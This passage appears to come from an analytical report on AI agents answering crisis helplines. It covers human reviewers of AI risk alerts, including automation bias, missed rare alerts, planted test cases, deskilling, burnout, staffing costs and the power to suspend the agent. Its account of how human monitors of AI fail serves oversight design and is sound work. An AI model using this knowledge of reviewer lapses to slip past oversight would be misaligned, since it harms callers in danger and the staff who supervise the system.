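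Training does not reliably prevent people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult advice with planted errors in three of six cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

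There is less evidence from mental health. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the diagnostic software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may exist because the software fails on cases that people also find difficult.

Some experts instead rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer 85.6% of the time when the AI disagreed. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time. Reviewers with this attitude would resist a monitor's mistakes but also dismiss many of its correct alerts. A service can't know in advance whether its own staff will rely on the AI too much or too little, so it has to measure this.

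### When most alerts are false

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested alerts about suicide risk in US neurology clinics. Their software estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days and flagged 596 of 7,732 appointments. In about half of these, a pop-up interrupted the clinician, and in the rest a quiet notice appeared in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to assess the patient after 42% of the pop-ups and 4% of the notices. They documented an assessment after only 22% of the pop-ups, up from 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

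The clinicians who ignored an alert were not necessarily careless, because they would rarely have learned of a suicide attempt afterwards. The software's estimates implied about 20 attempts after the flagged appointments, but the medical records showed none, though some patients may have gone to other hospitals.

Because alerts would be their main task, crisis line reviewers would presumably open every one, but they could still misjudge what they read. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in search experiments miss about 10% of targets when targets are common and 30–40% or more when they are rare. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. These are visual tasks, and reading a conversation may be different.

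Even so, a similar lapse would outweigh most improvements to the monitor. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations a day, the monitor flagged 95 of the 100 people at high risk. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 30% of the genuine alerts, only 66 or 67 of the 100 would get help. Raising the monitor's sensitivity from 95% to 99% would get help to about three more people.

A monitor that withholds uncertain predictions would spare reviewers some false alarms, but it could also lead them to miss more cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital clinicians, found that withholding such predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of missed cases. On a crisis line, the monitor should probably show reviewers its uncertain predictions and label them as uncertain.

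Telling reviewers to try harder may not work. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) found that signing a pledge before searching reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. Falsely telling people that they had missed cancers did reduce misses, but it also raised false alarms. A crisis line that deceived its reviewers this way could send police to more people who didn't need them.

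### Planting cases with known answers

Airport security tests its screeners in a more honest way. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener it was a test as soon as they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such planted cases also make people better at finding real ones. Students searched for a rare letter among similar letters. Planted cases raised their detection of real targets, from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment, with no significant rise in false alarms. In another experiment, the students looked for two letters but the planted cases contained only one of them, and detection of the other letter did not improve.

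A crisis line would therefore need to plant examples of every kind of problem it wants reviewers to catch, including veiled hints, bad replies by the agent and emergencies that the monitor rated as mild. It should also plant some among the unflagged conversations that reviewers sample, where the lack of a flag could mislead them.

Testing reviewers with planted cases takes little staff time. In the example, six people on duty handle 590 alerts a day, or about 33 each per eight-hour shift. Adding one planted case for every 20 real alerts would take about five staff hours a day, and each reviewer would see around 30 planted cases in 18 shifts. A reviewer who caught all 30 would probably be missing no more than about 10% of such cases. The software must reveal the test before anyone phones a relative or the police, and managers should tell staff that tests happen.

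The results would also help investigators. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on European law, points out that one decision rarely proves that somebody was biased, so investigators need records of many decisions.

A service encourages reviewers to dismiss alerts if its alert screen lets them do so with one click but makes them fill in a long form to escalate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when correction took extra effort.

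### Where experienced supervisors come from

Supervisors have usually worked as counsellors first, so a crisis line that replaces its counsellors with AI loses its usual source of new supervisors. The shortage may appear within a few years. Counsellors told Fichter that few of their colleagues stayed longer than two or three years, and some centres were already short of supervisors and reviewers.

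Staff who remain may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After AI became routine, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, so a change in patients could explain part of the fall.

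A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after stopping, a difference chance could easily explain. The trial also had the better design, so skill loss looks like a real possibility but far from certain.

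Both studies may understate the risk for crisis lines, because the doctors in them still carried out every procedure themselves. A supervisor who only reads an AI agent's transcripts no longer practises talking to people in crisis.

A service could give future supervisors experience by continuing to send some contacts to human counsellors. Keeping six people reading alerts around the clock takes about 31 full-time staff, if each works 1,700 hours a year. If they stay for three years, the service has to replace about ten a year. If each replacement first needs 1,000 hours of conversation with callers, counsellors would have to answer about 55 contacts a day, which is only about 0.5% of the contacts on a line that receives 10,000 a day.

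These contacts should be chosen at random, because the people who reach a counsellor on an AI line are mostly those in obvious danger and those who refuse to talk to software. A trainee who met only them would have little experience of ordinary conversations, or of quiet ones that slowly become dangerous. Taking 1% of contacts, or 100 a day, would be enough for the training and leave some for existing supervisors to practise on.

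### A shift made up of alerts

Crisis work is hard on people even when they handle a mix of easier and harder calls. Some respondents to Fichter's informal survey had colleagues with severe burnout or post-traumatic stress disorder. One respondent described shifts of up to 12 hours with a total of 15 minutes to recover from difficult calls, taken five minutes at a time.

Reviewers would see high-risk contacts 34 times as often as counsellors would. If counsellors answered all 10,000 contacts in the example, each would have a high-risk contact about once every six or seven shifts. A reviewer on the AI line would see about five in every shift.

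The nearest comparison is with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars to settle claims from moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025). Such work clearly can injure people, but there is no reliable figure for how often it does, because few studies have measured moderators' wellbeing and researchers don't agree on what to measure.

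Reading an alert could be easier than talking with the caller, especially since most alerts are false. But a counsellor often hears the caller grow calmer, while a reviewer may never learn what happened to the person, as with the many people Sona's clinicians could not reach.

A limit on alerts per shift would help with strain and attention. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. They often choose the items that take the least time, and harmful content stays online as a result. No study shows what the right limit is for crisis alerts. A limit of 30 per shift would raise the staff time in the example from 144 to 160 hours a day, and without those extra hours some alerts would go unread.

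Rotating staff between counselling and review is another sensible precaution, because it would keep reviewers in practice. Fichter recommends part-time roles in which experienced counsellors also supervise, coach and review, partly to ease burnout. The recommendation is based on counsellors' suggestions, not a trial. Reviewers also need a supervisor of their own. In Fichter's survey, counsellors who could reach a supervisor were much more likely to feel that their centre helped them cope.

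### What the staff would cost

The next table compares the number of people on duty at two lines. One handles 10,000 contacts a day, and the other handles 120, roughly the average for a centre in the 988 network.

The calculation assumes that contacts arrive at random at the same rate day and night, that a counsellor spends 30 minutes on each, and that the average wait must stay below two minutes. AI in the queue saves the counsellor three minutes per contact. Both AI arrangements use the 95% monitor from the earlier example, and separate staff handle the alerts. On the AI line, some people reach a counsellor because they ask for one or staff take over.

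| Arrangement | On duty at the large line | Staff hours a day | On duty at the small line | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answer every contact | 216 | 5,184 | 5 | 120 |
| AI talks to people in the queue | 201 | 4,824 | 6 | 144 |
| AI agent; 30% reach a counsellor | 75 | 1,800 | 4 | 96 |
| AI agent; 50% reach a counsellor | 117 | 2,808 | 5 | 120 |

At the large line, the AI agent saves a lot of work in any plausible case. The saving disappears only if about 97% of people end up with a counsellor. Planting cases, limiting alerts to 30 and giving counsellors a random 1% of contacts would together take about 71 hours a day. That is 2% of the 3,384 hours saved when 30% of people reach a counsellor, so a large operator can't claim that it lacks the resources for these measures.

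The small line saves little or nothing, because somebody has to be on duty even when there are no alerts. Using AI in the queue makes the line more expensive to run. An AI agent reduces staffing by one person per shift if 30% of people reach a counsellor, but not at all if half do. Higher pay can also cancel the saving. Among the paid counsellors in Fichter's survey, 36% earned $20 an hour or less. If the small line paid its counsellors $20 an hour before the change but needed more experienced staff at $25 afterwards, its wage bill would stay at $2,400 a day. It would also have to pay for the software and for new tests after every update.

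Small crisis lines could share reviewers, which would recover much of the saving. But they would then all depend on one team, which might know little about local services.

### Whether staff can switch the agent off

Reviewers who see one alert at a time may not notice that the whole system is failing. Sánchez describes a commercial model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. In that evaluation, the model missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A shift supervisor therefore needs running totals of alerts, dismissals and missed test cases, along with permission to suspend the agent without first asking a manager responsible for the budget.

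Permission to turn the agent off is of little use if nobody can take over. The 75 people on duty at the large line could handle at most 3,600 contacts a day, just over a third of the total. At the small line, the four people on duty could answer everyone, with an average wait of about six minutes. The staffing that makes AI a poor bargain for a small line also lets its supervisor turn the agent off without leaving people unanswered.

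### Freeing experienced staff for the hardest contacts

Supporters of AI can reply that experienced counsellors spend much of their time on contacts that don't need their skill. If software handled those contacts, the counsellors could give more time to people in danger.

Breast screening offers good evidence that people can supervise AI while doing less of the work themselves. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. But radiologists still made the final decisions, and they could check a flagged spot by looking at it. In crisis support, checking whether an AI agent has misjudged a caller can take as long as having the conversation.

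The gain for callers could still be large. If the large line kept all 216 people on duty and the agent handled 70% of contacts, counsellors could spend more than an hour and a half with each of the other 3,000 people, instead of half an hour. Counsellors would also need regular ordinary contacts so that the hardest cases didn't fill every shift. The longer conversations depend on the agent recognising who needs a counsellor, and on the service keeping its staff rather than using AI to cut its wage bill.
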